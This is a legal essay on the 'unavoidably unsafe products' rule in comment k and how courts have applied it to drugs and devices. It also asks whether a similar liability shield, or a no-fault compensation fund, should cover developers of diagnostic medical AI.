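# Comment k and medical AI: should the "unavoidably unsafe products" rule limit developers' liability?

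## What does comment k say, and what must an injured patient prove when it applies?

Comment k is a note on "unavoidably unsafe products" in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Under this rule, a useful product that nobody yet knows how to make safe is not defective, as long as the maker prepared it properly and sold it with a proper warning. A patient injured by such a product can still sue, but generally cannot win just by showing that the design was dangerous.

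The rule grew out of concern about drugs. It has come up for medical AI (software built by machine learning that diagnoses, recommends treatment or prescribes) because such software may help many patients but will still harm some. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Solaiman and Cohen, starts from the premise that AI could improve medical practice, but that errors "will certainly occur" and some of them will injure people. This raises the question of whether AI developers should have the protection that drug makers have.

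The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes the Restatement, which binds nobody until a state adopts it. But Horvath (2026) observes in *Medical Device Dangers* that courts parse this part of the Restatement much as they would a statute, so the exact wording of comment k matters a good deal.

### Strict liability, negligence and the three kinds of defect

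Comment k belongs to section 402A, which sets out strict liability for products. An injured person can still sue for negligence, the older route, but must then prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, which is hard for someone who hasn't seen how the product was made. Strict liability removes that burden. A business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took "all possible care".

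Roger Traynor, a California judge, first argued for strict liability in 1944, in the case of a waitress injured by a soda bottle that broke in her hand. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards, insure against them and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it. California's highest court adopted the idea in 1963, and most other states followed after section 402A appeared. Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so most disputes are about what counts as a defect.

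Courts recognise three kinds of product defect, and the drug DES (diethylstilbestrol) can illustrate all of them. DES is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. According to Page (1983), in *Generic Product Risks*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1947, three to four million women took it, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a vaginal cancer in those women's daughters. Some of the daughters filed at least 69 actions in San Francisco, and a typical complaint named 170 or more drug companies. This litigation led to *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California's decision that became the leading case on comment k.

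A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from what its maker intended. A batch of DES contaminated at the plant would have had such a defect, but the daughters did not allege one.

A design defect is a danger in the product as intended, so it is present in every unit. Every correctly made DES tablet carried the cancer risk. California had two tests for the design of ordinary products: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether its dangers outweighed its benefits. The feasibility of a safer alternative was a factor in the second test. The drug companies argued that nobody can redesign a drug, since a different formula is a different drug. The Supreme Court of California doubted this, because a plaintiff might show that one component caused the harm and the drug would have worked without it, or that less harmful drugs for preventing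 miscarriage were already available.

The third kind, failure to warn, concerns what the maker disclosed. The daughters alleged that the companies knew DES contained a cancer-causing substance and told neither the women nor their doctors. But a company that sold DES in 1950 might have had no way to discover what researchers reported in 1971. Whether that excuses the company depends on the standard of liability.

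### The wording

William Prosser, the law professor who drafted section 402A as the ALI's Reporter, began comment k by describing products that nobody can make safe for their intended and ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge." He added that such products are especially common among drugs.

Even the opening of comment k has caused trouble. Henderson and Twerski (2015), in *Drug Design Liability*, point out that every product carries some danger that no redesign could remove without destroying its usefulness. A car without an engine would be much safer, but nobody could drive it. This kind of danger doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. By tying the rule to the state of knowledge, Prosser brought in the separate issue of whether the maker could have discovered the risk at the time of sale. That issue calls for evidence of what the maker could have learned from the science,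 while the question of whether a danger could be removed calls for evidence of what engineers or chemists could have built.

Prosser's main example is the Pasteur vaccine for rabies. The vaccine quite often had serious and damaging effects, but the disease invariably killed, so selling and using the vaccine was justified despite the high risk. Under comment k, such a product is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if it is "properly prepared, and accompanied by proper directions and warning". Liability under section 402A depends on those terms, so comment k treats the product as not defective, rather than merely excusing the seller of a defective one.

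Prosser extended the same treatment to "many other drugs, vaccines, and the like", many of which can be sold only to physicians or by prescription. He did not say how risky or how beneficial a drug must be to qualify. Page thinks Prosser's phrase can reasonably cover every prescription drug, because federal law already requires a prescription for any medicine too toxic to take unsupervised.

The second half of the comment turns to new and experimental drugs. There is too little medical experience with these drugs to give assurance of safety, "or perhaps even of purity of ingredients", but the experience that exists may still justify selling them. The remark about purity is odd, since an impure dose is a textbook manufacturing defect. Henderson and Twerski think Prosser should have left this half out. They suggest that, at most, it might make sense when a patient knowingly accepts an experimental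 drug that could contain an undiscovered contaminant, a situation that has never played much part in products liability.

The comment ends by repeating its conditions, which require the seller to prepare and market the product properly and to give a proper warning where the situation calls for one. A seller who meets them is not strictly liable merely for supplying an "apparently useful and desirable product" with a "known but apparently reasonable risk".

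The conditions on preparation and warning are explicit, though Horvath reports that some courts do not insist on them even when they acknowledge the plain words. Horvath finds four more conditions that a court could draw from the text: nobody can make the product safe, it carries serious risks, it offers a substantial benefit, and the benefit outweighs the risk. The comment leaves open whether a maker has to establish any of these or whether belonging to the right class of product is enough.

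### How the comment came to be written

The drafting history is some evidence against reading comment k as a blanket exemption for drugs. According to the Supreme Court of California, an ALI member proposed at the 1961 meeting that section 402A exempt prescription drugs, arguing that strict liability for them would be "against the public interest" because it would tend to stifle medical research and testing. Prosser agreed that the problem was real and suggested dealing with it in the comments. The members voted down the exemption, then voted down a motion to state it in a comment. In 1962 the Institute approved section 402A with comment k.

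The court called the 1961 discussion "rather confusing", and Page, who examined the proceedings in detail, is more critical. The motion did not distinguish side effects from contamination, although nobody could seriously have wanted to exempt makers of contaminated drugs. The speakers also did not distinguish side effects that a maker had disclosed from those discovered later. Prosser favoured an exemption for "relatively new, experimental, and uncertain drugs", which he defined broadly enough to include nearly all prescription drugs and some over-the-counter ones. According to Page, he was offering more than the motion had asked for.

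The draft voted on in 1962 covered only food and products for "intimate bodily use". A 1964 version extended the rule to "any product". *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) notes that the ALI approved the section that year. It was published in 1965. (Horvath also dates the floor debate over drugs to 1964, but the published proceedings of that debate are from the 1961 meeting.) The comments stayed almost the same from the narrow draft to the broad one, so Prosser had written comment k for a much narrower rule than the one it came to qualify.

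Henderson and Twerski give a political explanation for the episode. They think that after the two defeats Prosser must have felt free to keep drugs within section 402A, but also bound to acknowledge that drugs deserved gentler treatment, and that the comment helped protect the whole section from attack. This is an inference about motive, but it fits the votes better than the view that the members wanted drugs left out.

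### Why commentators call it a negligence rule

In 1988 the Supreme Court of California reported a general consensus that comment k, although it purports to explain strict liability, is in fact based on negligence. The reasoning is that if the maker prepared the drug correctly, its liability depends on the warning, and it has to warn only of dangers that it knew of or should have known of when it sold the drug. That test examines the maker's conduct, whereas strict liability was supposed to consider only the product.

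Under truly strict liability for failure to warn, the reason for the missing warning would not matter. If no scientific method of the time could have revealed the cancer risk, the company that sold DES in 1950 would still be liable under a strict rule because its tablets lacked a warning they needed, but it would not be liable under comment k. *Strict Liability for Prescription Drugs* (Siggins, 1986) describes the result as combining strict liability for manufacturing flaws with negligence principles for the rest.

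Pushaw, defending earlier work by the legal scholar George Priest, argues that the drafters of section 402A meant strict liability chiefly for manufacturing defects and expected negligence to keep governing designs and warnings for all products. Of 54 examples in the comments, 51 concern manufacturing defects. If that is right, comment k originally took very little away from injured patients and became a real exception only when courts, from the late 1960s, extended strict liability to design. Other scholars dispute Priest's reading and think that section 402A covered some unsafe designs from the start. This history matters less to a patient suing now, because strict liability for design is available against the makers of most products and comment k stands in the way of using it.

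### What the patient can still prove

The Supreme Court of California, which applied comment k to all prescription drugs, was careful to say that drug makers were not "free of all liability". On its reading the position is this:

| Claim | What the patient must prove, besides causation | When comment k applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This unit differed from what the maker intended | Survives, and remains strict |
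| Failure to warn | The maker did not disclose a risk that it knew of or could have known of at the time | Survives |
| Negligence | The maker failed to take reasonable care, for example in testing | Survives |
| Strict liability for design | The product as intended was too dangerous, however careful the maker | Lost |

Patients lose less under comment k than it may seem. Most states already made liability for a missing warning depend on what the maker could have known, whatever the product, so comment k gave drug makers little extra protection against warning claims. It made more difference to design claims. The daughters in the DES litigation could not recover just by persuading a jury that the drug's dangers outweighed its benefits. The court also rejected their claims for breach of warranty, because treating the sale of a drug as a promise that it was fit for its purpose would in effect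 have restored strict liability.

Horvath calls comment k a "liability shield". That is fair if "shield" means a lower standard of liability rather than immunity, since the maker is still liable for defective batches, failure to warn of knowable risks, and negligence. But the table describes only one court's version of the rule. Courts broadly agree that comment k bars strict liability claims over design. Horvath found some that also bar strict liability claims over warnings or manufacture, a number that bar warranty claims, and a few that bar even negligence claims, which brings the shield much closer to immunity. In 2016, for example, a federal court applying Alabama law threw out a claim that a drug maker had designed its product negligently.

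### Warning the doctor

This leaves failure to warn as the most likely claim for most patients, but the learned intermediary doctrine narrows it. Under that doctrine, a maker of prescription products meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor and need not warn the patient. The Supreme Court of California held that a maker that adequately warns the doctor is not liable if the doctor does not pass the warning on. The patient must therefore prove that the warning to the doctor was inadequate.

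The doctrine relies on doctors to match products to patients. A drug that is too dangerous for most patients may be right for a few, and a trained doctor decides who should get it. Henderson and Twerski accept that this works for routine choices but doubt that it always does. They cite a 2011 study by Jon Duke and colleagues, which found that the average drug label listed seventy side effects, and that labels for the more commonly prescribed drugs listed around a hundred. They also think it reasonable to assume that doctors keep prescribing what they are used to after something better has arrived. A maker that gives a complete warning has met its duty even if the warning does the patient no good.

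## Which medical products get the protection, and who decides?

Comment k gives one clear example, the rabies vaccine, and leaves courts to decide which other products qualify. Some courts protect the makers of all prescription drugs. Others examine the drug that injured the patient and protect its maker only if the drug was unavoidably dangerous. Otherwise, the maker faces strict liability for the design, as the maker of an ordinary product would.

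Horvath found rulings on drugs, vaccines or blood products from 26 state high courts. Twelve decide case by case whether comment k applies, eleven protect a whole category (usually all prescription drugs), and three refuse to apply comment k at all. The few courts that have considered over-the-counter medicines have not barred strict liability claims against their makers.

### The Kearl test

The best-known version of the case-by-case approach comes from the California Court of Appeal, in *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* (1985). The trial judge hears evidence without the jury and answers three questions about the product as it stood when the maker distributed it:

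1. Did the maker intend it to provide an "exceptionally important benefit", so that its availability was highly desirable?
2. Was the risk both substantial and unavoidable?
3. Did the interest in having the product available outweigh the interest in holding the maker to account through strict liability for its design?

If the judge answers yes to all three questions, comment k applies. Otherwise, the jury decides whether the design was defective under the ordinary strict liability rule.

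On the second question, the judge must consider whether another product would have achieved the full purpose just as well. An earlier federal case, *Brochu v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1981), shows the kind of facts that would matter. The plaintiff had taken a contraceptive pill with twice as much oestrogen as another pill from the same company. There was evidence that the weaker pill worked equally well, so it would be hard to call the stronger pill's extra risk unavoidable.

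In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), the Supreme Court of Idaho took the same approach as *Kearl*. New Jersey's highest court had already endorsed case-by-case decisions in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), but that case is weaker support because it was about a missing warning rather than a design.

### Brown v. Superior Court

In the DES litigation, a judge ruled before any trial that the drug companies could not be strictly liable for the drug's design. The Court of Appeal agreed, which put it in potential conflict with Kearl, and the Supreme Court of California took the case.

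In 1988 the court unanimously decided, in an opinion by Justice Stanley Mosk, to apply comment k to all prescription drugs. It rejected two other options. One was to hold drug makers strictly liable for design defects, and even for failing to warn of risks that nobody could have known about. The other was to follow Kearl and Toner and apply comment k only to drugs that a judge found unavoidably dangerous.

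Mosk conceded to the daughters that the usual reasons for strict liability could justify applying it to drugs too, and that more testing before sale might sometimes reveal a danger. But he thought drugs differed from other products in two ways. People use lawnmowers and perfume for convenience or pleasure, whereas they may need a drug to stay alive. And a drug, unlike a wheelchair, will unavoidably harm some of its users. The court therefore had to consider the public's interest in having drugs available at an affordable price. Companies afraid of large judgments might abandon research or keep useful drugs off the market, and the cost of insurance could make medicines unaffordable for the people who most needed them. Delaying a drug until scientists had discovered more of its side effects might make it safer, but patients who needed it in the meantime would go without.

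These are reasons for treating drugs differently from lawnmowers, but they don't explain why a bad drug should get the same treatment as a good one. The court acknowledged that it "seems unjust" to give the makers of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, the same protection as the makers of penicillin. It also said that a method of separating useful drugs from clearly harmful ones would "deserve serious consideration". But it argued that trying to separate them would itself discourage companies from developing drugs, and it made four objections to Kearl's method.

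The main concern was that a company launching a drug could not know which standard of liability would apply, because a judge might decide years later that the drug's benefit had not been important enough or that another product would have met the same need. Even a company that deserved the protection would have to pay for a hearing to get it.

The court also pointed out that a drug's merit depends on the patient. The drug that injured one person might have been the better choice for that person and the worse choice for someone else, so a judge could not say which of two drugs was better in general. Different judges might then reach opposite conclusions about the same drug, and an appeal court would have to uphold both if each was supported by substantial evidence. A judge and jury might also disagree within a single case. If the judge decided that a drug did not qualify for the protection,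 the jury would then weigh much the same evidence about risks and benefits and might find the design acceptable.

The last two objections are mostly about Kearl's procedure. A state could avoid some of the inconsistency by having an appeals court settle each drug's status once, as a question of law. The point about patients is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply only to Kearl. A jury may also have to compare drugs when a patient claims that the maker designed one negligently.

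The court's arguments from the wording of comment k and from other states' rulings were weaker. It conceded that comment k was unclear about whether it covered all prescription drugs, and Prosser's phrase "many other drugs" is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers every one. The court relied partly on the fact that almost all jurisdictions that had adopted comment k read it broadly. But its count included federal and lower courts, and it acknowledged that most decisions had adopted the rule without analysing the language in detail. In Horvath's list of state rulings, the ten from before 1988 are evenly split between broad and narrow readings. From 1988 onwards, ten more states read comment k narrowly and six, including California, read it broadly. Brown is the leading case, but most state high courts that have ruled have not followed it.

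### The evidence about prices

The court said that the threat to the supply and price of drugs was "far from theoretical", citing examples from the drug companies. One company said that the only anti-nausea drug for pregnant women left the market in 1983 because insuring it cost almost as much as it earned. Manufacturers had also refused to supply a new influenza vaccine until the government took on the risk of lawsuits.

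The most detailed example was the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 was an insurance reserve. Lawsuits rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985. Only two makers remained after a third left the market, blaming its exposure to liability and the difficulty of getting insurance.

This is good evidence that litigation can make a vaccine much more expensive. It is much weaker evidence about strict liability because, as the court noted, almost all jurisdictions already followed comment k when this happened. The court reasonably concluded that a harsher rule would not help, but one could equally conclude that comment k does little to hold prices down. The court had no comparison between places with and without the protection, which it would have needed to choose between these readings.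 The count of lawsuits also doesn't show what the plaintiffs alleged or how many of them won. Even without the $8 reserve, a dose in 1986 would have cost $3.40, about thirty times the whole price in 1982, so something besides the reserve also raised the price.

In a footnote, the court took no position on whether any of these products had benefited public health, and claimed only a "rational connection" between liability and the cost and availability of drugs.

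### Warnings after Brown

Eight years later, a drug company tried to extend Brown to warnings. Wilma Peggy Carlin had taken Halcion, a prescription sleeping pill, between 1987 and 1992. She alleged that its maker, Upjohn, knew the drug could cause severe physical and mental harm but failed to warn of this. Upjohn replied that a drug maker could be liable for failing to warn only if it had been negligent.

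The court disagreed. In *Carlin v. Superior Court*, Mosk (1996), who had also written *Brown*, held that drug makers are strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that were known or reasonably knowable to science when they distributed the drug. If a company's own tests show no danger but other scientists report one, the company might reasonably trust its own results, and this could defeat a negligence claim. Under *Carlin*, it would still be liable if the scientific community knew of the danger, even if the rest of the industry gave no warning either.

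Mosk described this standard as partly a hybrid of strict liability and negligence. He thought Brown's reasoning about design did not apply to warnings, because a company that has to warn only of knowable risks is not liable for flaws it could not have discovered. Holding companies liable for missing knowable risks might even lead to more safety research. He also said that strict liability would not apply if a company gave the FDA all its data about an alleged risk and the agency refused to allow a warning.

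### From drugs to devices

The ALI tried to replace comment k in 1998. Section 6(c) of its Restatement (Third) of Torts covers prescription drugs and medical devices, and treats a design as defective only if reasonable doctors who knew the foreseeable risks and benefits would not prescribe the product to any class of patients. This answers the objection that merit varies by patient, because a drug that is right for one group passes even if it is wrong for everybody else. It also partly answers the thalidomide problem, since the maker of a drug that is right for nobody gets no protection. The test is still very favourable to makers, and Horvath describes section 6(c) as largely shielding both drugs and devices. Courts have nevertheless kept using comment k.

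Prosser did not mention devices in comment k, and Horvath gives several reasons why courts might have hesitated to add them. Engineers can redesign a device to make it safer more often than chemists can redesign a drug. Roughly half of all devices are in the FDA's lowest-risk class, which excludes anything that sustains life. Federal law already blocks most claims over the highest-risk devices.

The California Court of Appeal extended *Brown* by applying comment k to implanted prescription devices in *Hufft v. Horowitz* (1992). In *Artiglio v. Superior Court* (1994), it accepted that an implant is not strictly "prescribed", because the doctor provides it directly, but still protected the implant because patients can get it only through a doctor. The Court of Appeal is an intermediate court, and Horvath notes that California's highest court has not ruled on devices.

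*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), from the Supreme Court of Washington, concerned a device that stays outside the patient's body, a robot for keyhole surgery that a hospital buys and a surgeon operates. Washington and Connecticut are the two states whose highest courts apply comment k to a whole category of devices. But the court in *Taylor* held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. This makes it harder for the maker of such a machine to show that it gave a proper warning, because it could otherwise have argued under the learned intermediary doctrine that warning the surgeon was enough.

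### How courts treat devices in practice

For a wider view, Horvath collected 206 decisions on comment k and medical devices, issued between 1978 and June 2024. More than half concerned surgical mesh or artificial hips, and none concerned a laboratory diagnostic test. In 197 of them he could tell, at least roughly, how far the court thought the protection reached:

| How the court applied comment k | Decisions |
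|---|---|
| To all medical devices | 25 |
| To a category of devices | 67 |
| To all devices or a category, unclear which | 5 |
| Case by case | 72 |
| Not at all | 6 |
| Case by case or not at all, unclear which | 22 |

Courts have taken the broad approach in 97 decisions and the narrow approach in 100. Horvath concludes that courts protect devices more broadly than drugs, but he admits that the comparison is imperfect because his drug figures cover only state high courts, while his device figures cover courts at every level.

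Courts that protect a category of devices disagree about which category. Most chose prescription devices, but Horvath found nine different definitions, including implanted devices and devices available only through a doctor. Courts also differ on whether the maker must have met comment k's conditions. Those that gave wider protection were less likely to require an adequate warning. Half of the case-by-case decisions required one, compared with 27% of those that protected a category and 12% of those that protected every device.

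The court's choice of approach nearly always decided the design claim. Strict liability claims over design failed 91% of the time under a broad approach and survived 92% of the time under a narrow one. This is partly true by definition, since a broad approach is meant to bar such claims. The results at the pleading stage are more informative, because patients would not normally have had access to the company's documents by then. Only two claims survived in the 48 cases where a court applied comment k broadly at that stage, while 17 of 19 survived under a narrow approach.

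A federal trial judge usually decides which products get the protection. Federal courts issued 91% of the device decisions between 2004 and 2023, mostly in cases where they had to apply state law. Where a state's highest court has not ruled, the federal judge has to predict what it would say. Pennsylvania produced more of these cases than any other state, and its highest court has never settled the question for devices. In about three quarters of the cases, federal judges predicted that it would protect devices broadly, and in the rest they predicted narrow protection. A patient's claim can therefore depend on which judge hears it, as the Brown court feared would happen under Kearl.

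### Brown in 2026

California's highest court revisited Brown on 3 August 2026, in a dispute over two HIV drugs made by Gilead Sciences. Stempel (2026) reports in *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead* that the court ruled 6–1 for the company, ending negligence claims by an estimated 24,000 patients.

The patients had taken the drug TDF and alleged that it injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. Gilead had been developing a related drug, TAF, but stopped in 2004 after a 14-day trial with 30 people. It resumed work on TAF in 2010 and got FDA approval in 2015. The patients alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect its sales of TDF, which Gilead denied. The patients accepted that TDF was not defective and sued only over the delay, so comment k was not directly at issue.

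Groban (2026), writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, concluded that a drug maker owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to bring a possibly safer one to market. He reasoned that early trials are too small to establish that a new drug is safer, and that such a duty would push companies to run expensive trials of backup drugs and put less into treatments for other diseases.

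Groban treated Brown as good law. He cited it for the rule that a patient who challenges a drug's design must prove negligence, for the point that which drug is better depends on the patient, and for the danger that liability will discourage research. He also repeated its warning about insurance and prices, but omitted its caveat that the price rises had happened under comment k. He did acknowledge that Brown concerned strict liability, which might bring more claims than negligence would. Even so, the 2026 decision extends Brown's argument considerably by using these concerns to limit negligence claims, which the court had preserved in 1988 when it relied on the same concerns to reject strict liability.

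Patients can still sue over a negligent design. Groban suggested that a patient might prove that a design was negligent by pointing to an alternative whose benefits outweighed the burden of adopting it. That comparison is similar to the one judges had to make under Kearl, so drug makers in California still face some of the uncertainty that Brown was meant to remove, although the patient now has to prove carelessness too.

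The majority did not decide whether a maker could ever be liable for negligence that leads to injury from a nondefective drug. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, who agreed with the result, would have ruled that it could not. Justice Kelli Evans dissented. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026), a law firm's report on the case, Evans accused the majority of giving drug makers "sweeping immunity" and urged the state legislature to consider whether they should have it.

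## What is the argument for protecting medical AI, and what would injured patients be left with?

The Supreme Court of California protected drug makers largely because it feared that lawsuits would keep useful medicines off the market. Thomas raises the same worry about medical software in *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability (Part II)*, a short post for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard where he was a student fellow in 2016–17. He finds the comparison with drugs apt but ultimately doesn't recommend comment k.

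### Why strict liability might be too harsh

Thomas expects doctors to exercise less discretion as software takes over more of their decisions, which would make it harder for an injured patient to prove that a doctor was negligent. The patient might instead sue the software's developer. Thomas thinks strict liability works well for most consumer products, such as exploding soda cans.

Thomas thinks it would be too much for medical software, because even an algorithm far better than a human doctor will sometimes be wrong. He cites a Stanford algorithm that diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at least as well as expert dermatologists. He puts its accuracy at less than 75% and concludes that its creators could be liable for a misdiagnosis "one out of every four times it's used". Companies facing such certain losses would stop developing these tools, and patients would lose their benefits.

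Comment k is relevant because the law has already dealt with a similar problem with drugs. Some patients will always have allergic reactions or other side effects, just as an algorithm will always make some errors. Thomas assumes these errors are unavoidable in the sense comment k requires, which is open to dispute.

Recent results support his premise that software can do better than doctors and still make many mistakes. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%. The system was still wrong in about one in six of the hard cases and one in five of the emergency cases.

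The doctors were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send its hardest cases to specialists. The diagnoses were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) cautions that the test did not establish patient outcomes. We cannot tell from these figures how many patients the errors would have injured.

### Does one error in four mean liability one time in four?

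Even under strict liability, developers pay only when a defect causes an injury, not for every error, so Thomas's figure is wrong.

Many errors injure nobody. A doctor may notice that the software is wrong, or a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy. A single accuracy rate can combine these errors with missed cancers.

An AI can make an error without being defective. In a design claim, the patient usually must identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could practicably have sold instead. The doctor and lawyer Griffin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care*, thinks patients will usually do better by proposing a different data set or a software change than by arguing that the hospital should have used no AI. Even AI with notable flaws often outperforms people working alone.

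As an example of misleading data, he cites an algorithm at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma or were over 100 years old. Emergency staff considered these patients so vulnerable that they gave them antibiotics before entering them in the electronic record, which made the recorded treatment times wrong. A hospital that trusted the ratings might have treated these patients less aggressively. A patient harmed in this way could argue that the developer should have corrected the data.

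A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 500 people each have a melanoma. Doctors working alone would miss 75 of the melanomas, and the software misses 50. With a better training set, the software would have caught 20 of those 50. Assume that every miss injures the patient and that every patient with a good claim sues and wins.

| Rule | Misses the developer pays for | Injured patients it does not pay |
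|---|---|---|
| Liability for every error | 50 | 0 |
| Strict liability for a design defect | Up to 20 | At least 30 |
| Comment k | None, if the developer was careful and labelled the software properly | 50 |

Thomas's calculation assumes the rule in the top row. Under a design-defect test, 30 of the patients would lose because software trained on the better data would have missed their melanomas too. The other 20 would still have to show that the developer could practicably have used that data and that doing so would not have made the software worse overall. Under comment k, they would have to prove negligence, for example by showing that a careful developer would have used the better data.

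The result could be harsher for developers in a state where courts judge a product by what an ordinary consumer would expect. If patients came to expect software to catch nearly every melanoma, a jury might find it defective for missing some that no software trained on available data would have caught. Thomas's fear is more realistic under that test, although the patient would still have to prove a defect and an injury.

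The example also gives Thomas a better argument than his one-in-four figure. The software misses 25 fewer melanomas than the doctors, yet its developer might have to pay for 20 misses without having been careless. Jorstad (2020) notes in *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* that a competent doctor, by contrast, is not liable merely for a mistaken diagnosis. Outperforming doctors might not help the developer much in court, because Griffin expects courts to compare an AI system with other AI systems and with its maker's own specifications. A hospital that replaced doctors with safer software could therefore end up with fewer injuries but more successful claims.

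### Would developers really withdraw?

Thomas offers no evidence that they would, and some evidence suggests they might not. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, reports that the FDA had authorised 692 medical devices that use AI by October 2023. One of them, IDx-DR, looks for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and in 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the agency allowed on the market. Its developer carries malpractice insurance and has agreed to cover the liability of doctors who use it. So at least one company decided it could sell a diagnostic tool and accept responsibility for the tool's mistakes.

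But this doesn't show how developers would react to a run of large judgments. When Griffin wrote in 2021, courts had decided hardly any medical AI cases, so developers had little experience of losing them. Insurance may become unaffordable once lawsuits begin, as it did for the makers of the whooping cough vaccine in the 1980s.

The number of lawsuits matters as well as the number of errors. Jorstad cites an estimate that only one in 25 patients with a viable malpractice claim sues. At that rate, even 50 viable claims in the melanoma example would lead to only two lawsuits. Patients might be more willing to sue a large technology company than their own doctor, but Thomas's argument needs some estimate of how many would.

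Jorstad also quotes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee on a narrower worry about innovation, that strict liability would favour established, well-funded companies and keep smaller ones out. This is more plausible than a general withdrawal from the market, since a large company can absorb losses that would bankrupt a start-up. Patients would still be worse off if the start-ups had the better ideas.

### What patients could still claim

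Thomas's main reservation about comment k concerns injured patients. People injured by drugs usually claim that the company failed to test the drug adequately or failed to warn of its risks. He doubts that either claim would work against medical software.

He predicts that developers will train their algorithms on hundreds of thousands or even millions of pieces of data, and keep testing and refining them after hospitals start using them. A patient would therefore struggle to show that the testing was inadequate. The testing would also reveal the error rate very precisely, leaving little chance that an error would be unknown or undisclosed. If doctors are also harder to sue, a patient may have nobody to claim against, and all 50 patients in the melanoma example could go uncompensated.

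This seems too pessimistic about warning claims. A company can know its error rate without publishing it, and Griffin warns that AI companies may limit what they disclose. A published average can also hide large differences between patients. Griffin notes that a data set with too few people from some groups can hide differences in their risk of disease or in how well a treatment works. Software that misses 10% of melanomas overall might miss 30% of those in people with dark skin, and their doctors would not learn this from a label that gives only the average.

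Some risks wouldn't show up in an error rate. In January 2020, Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, agreed to pay $145 million to settle US criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company in return for using its software to influence prescriptions. The software displayed alerts to doctors, and prosecutors said that Practice Fusion had let drug companies help design them. The alerts did not necessarily use machine learning, but a developer could influence an AI system's recommendations in the same way, and a doctor would want to know about it.

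Thomas's argument is stronger in the case of developers that test thoroughly and disclose everything. Injured patients would have no failure-to-warn claim against them, just like patients who suffer a side effect listed on a drug's label.

Patients who do have a claim may find it hard to prove. Courts usually want expert evidence about complex products, and federal judges assess it partly by asking whether the expert's theory has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether other scientists accept it. Griffin thinks AI companies will have the advantage on all four points because they will employ most of the experts and run most of the tests. This would hamper patients whether they had to prove negligence under comment k or a design defect without it.

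### A compensation fund

Since neither ordinary strict liability nor comment k seems to fit medical AI, Thomas suggests copying the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. A small tax on every vaccine pays for the program. Patients report their injuries to the government, which reviews each report and compensates those who qualify. Patients don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

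For medical AI, a small percentage of the cost of treatment would go into a fund whenever a doctor used an algorithm. The fund would pay injured patients without holding the doctor or the developer liable. In the melanoma example, it could compensate all 50, including the 30 who would lose under a design-defect test.

The vaccine programme relies on a table of the complications that can support a claim. Thomas admits that a table for software would be harder to write because the injuries will change as the algorithms do. A developer might retrain its software on new images, and the new version might miss a type of melanoma that the old one caught. Sharkey explains that in 2023 the FDA outlined a way for developers to get planned changes approved in advance instead of applying again for each one. A table based on one version of the software could quickly go out of date. Thomas would update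 the table more often and let patients claim for complications that were not yet on it.

Missed diagnoses create another problem, which he does not discuss. A bad reaction to a vaccine is a new illness, but a patient whose melanoma the software missed already had cancer, so the fund would have to decide how much harm the delay had done. It could not determine that from an entry for "missed melanoma", and reviewers might need much the same medical evidence as a court.

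The levy might not be small, either. Suppose the software had to examine 50,000 people to encounter those 500 melanomas, and compensation averaged $100,000 for each of the 50 misses. The fund would need $5 million, or $100 for every person examined, before paying its staff. The cost would be lower if the fund paid only for errors that better software would have avoided, but then somebody would have to identify those errors, which is the dispute Thomas wants to avoid.

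Under a flat levy, a careless developer would also pay as much as a careful one. The fund could charge more for software with a worse safety record, as insurers do, but it would need reliable injury data to set the price.

Jorstad considers a different kind of fund, which hospitals or other providers would offer to patients who agreed to an AI diagnosis. Binding arbitration might settle the amount. The fund would save time and legal costs, but lawyers might bring more claims once they knew payment was guaranteed, and a patient who thought the payment too low might still sue unless they had waived that right. Thomas does not say whether his fund would replace lawsuits completely. If it did, developers would have more protection than comment k gives them, because they would no longer be liable for negligence.

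### Other views on drug-style protection

Thomas gives comment k only a few paragraphs, and Griffin gives it less. Griffin writes, when discussing warnings, that "some argue" that some AI products are unavoidably unsafe, without saying that he agrees. His example is *Taylor*, the Washington case about a surgical robot. A surgeon controlled that robot throughout the operation, so the case is weak authority for protecting software that makes a diagnosis.

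Jorstad, who writes about AI that reads mammograms, suggests that new FDA rules might shield developers from liability. This could encourage investment and reduce what hospitals pay for the software, but the hospitals would take on the liability, so injured patients would still have somebody to sue. Jorstad does not mention comment k, and repeats the 1998 Restatement's lenient design test for drugs and devices without arguing for applying it to AI.

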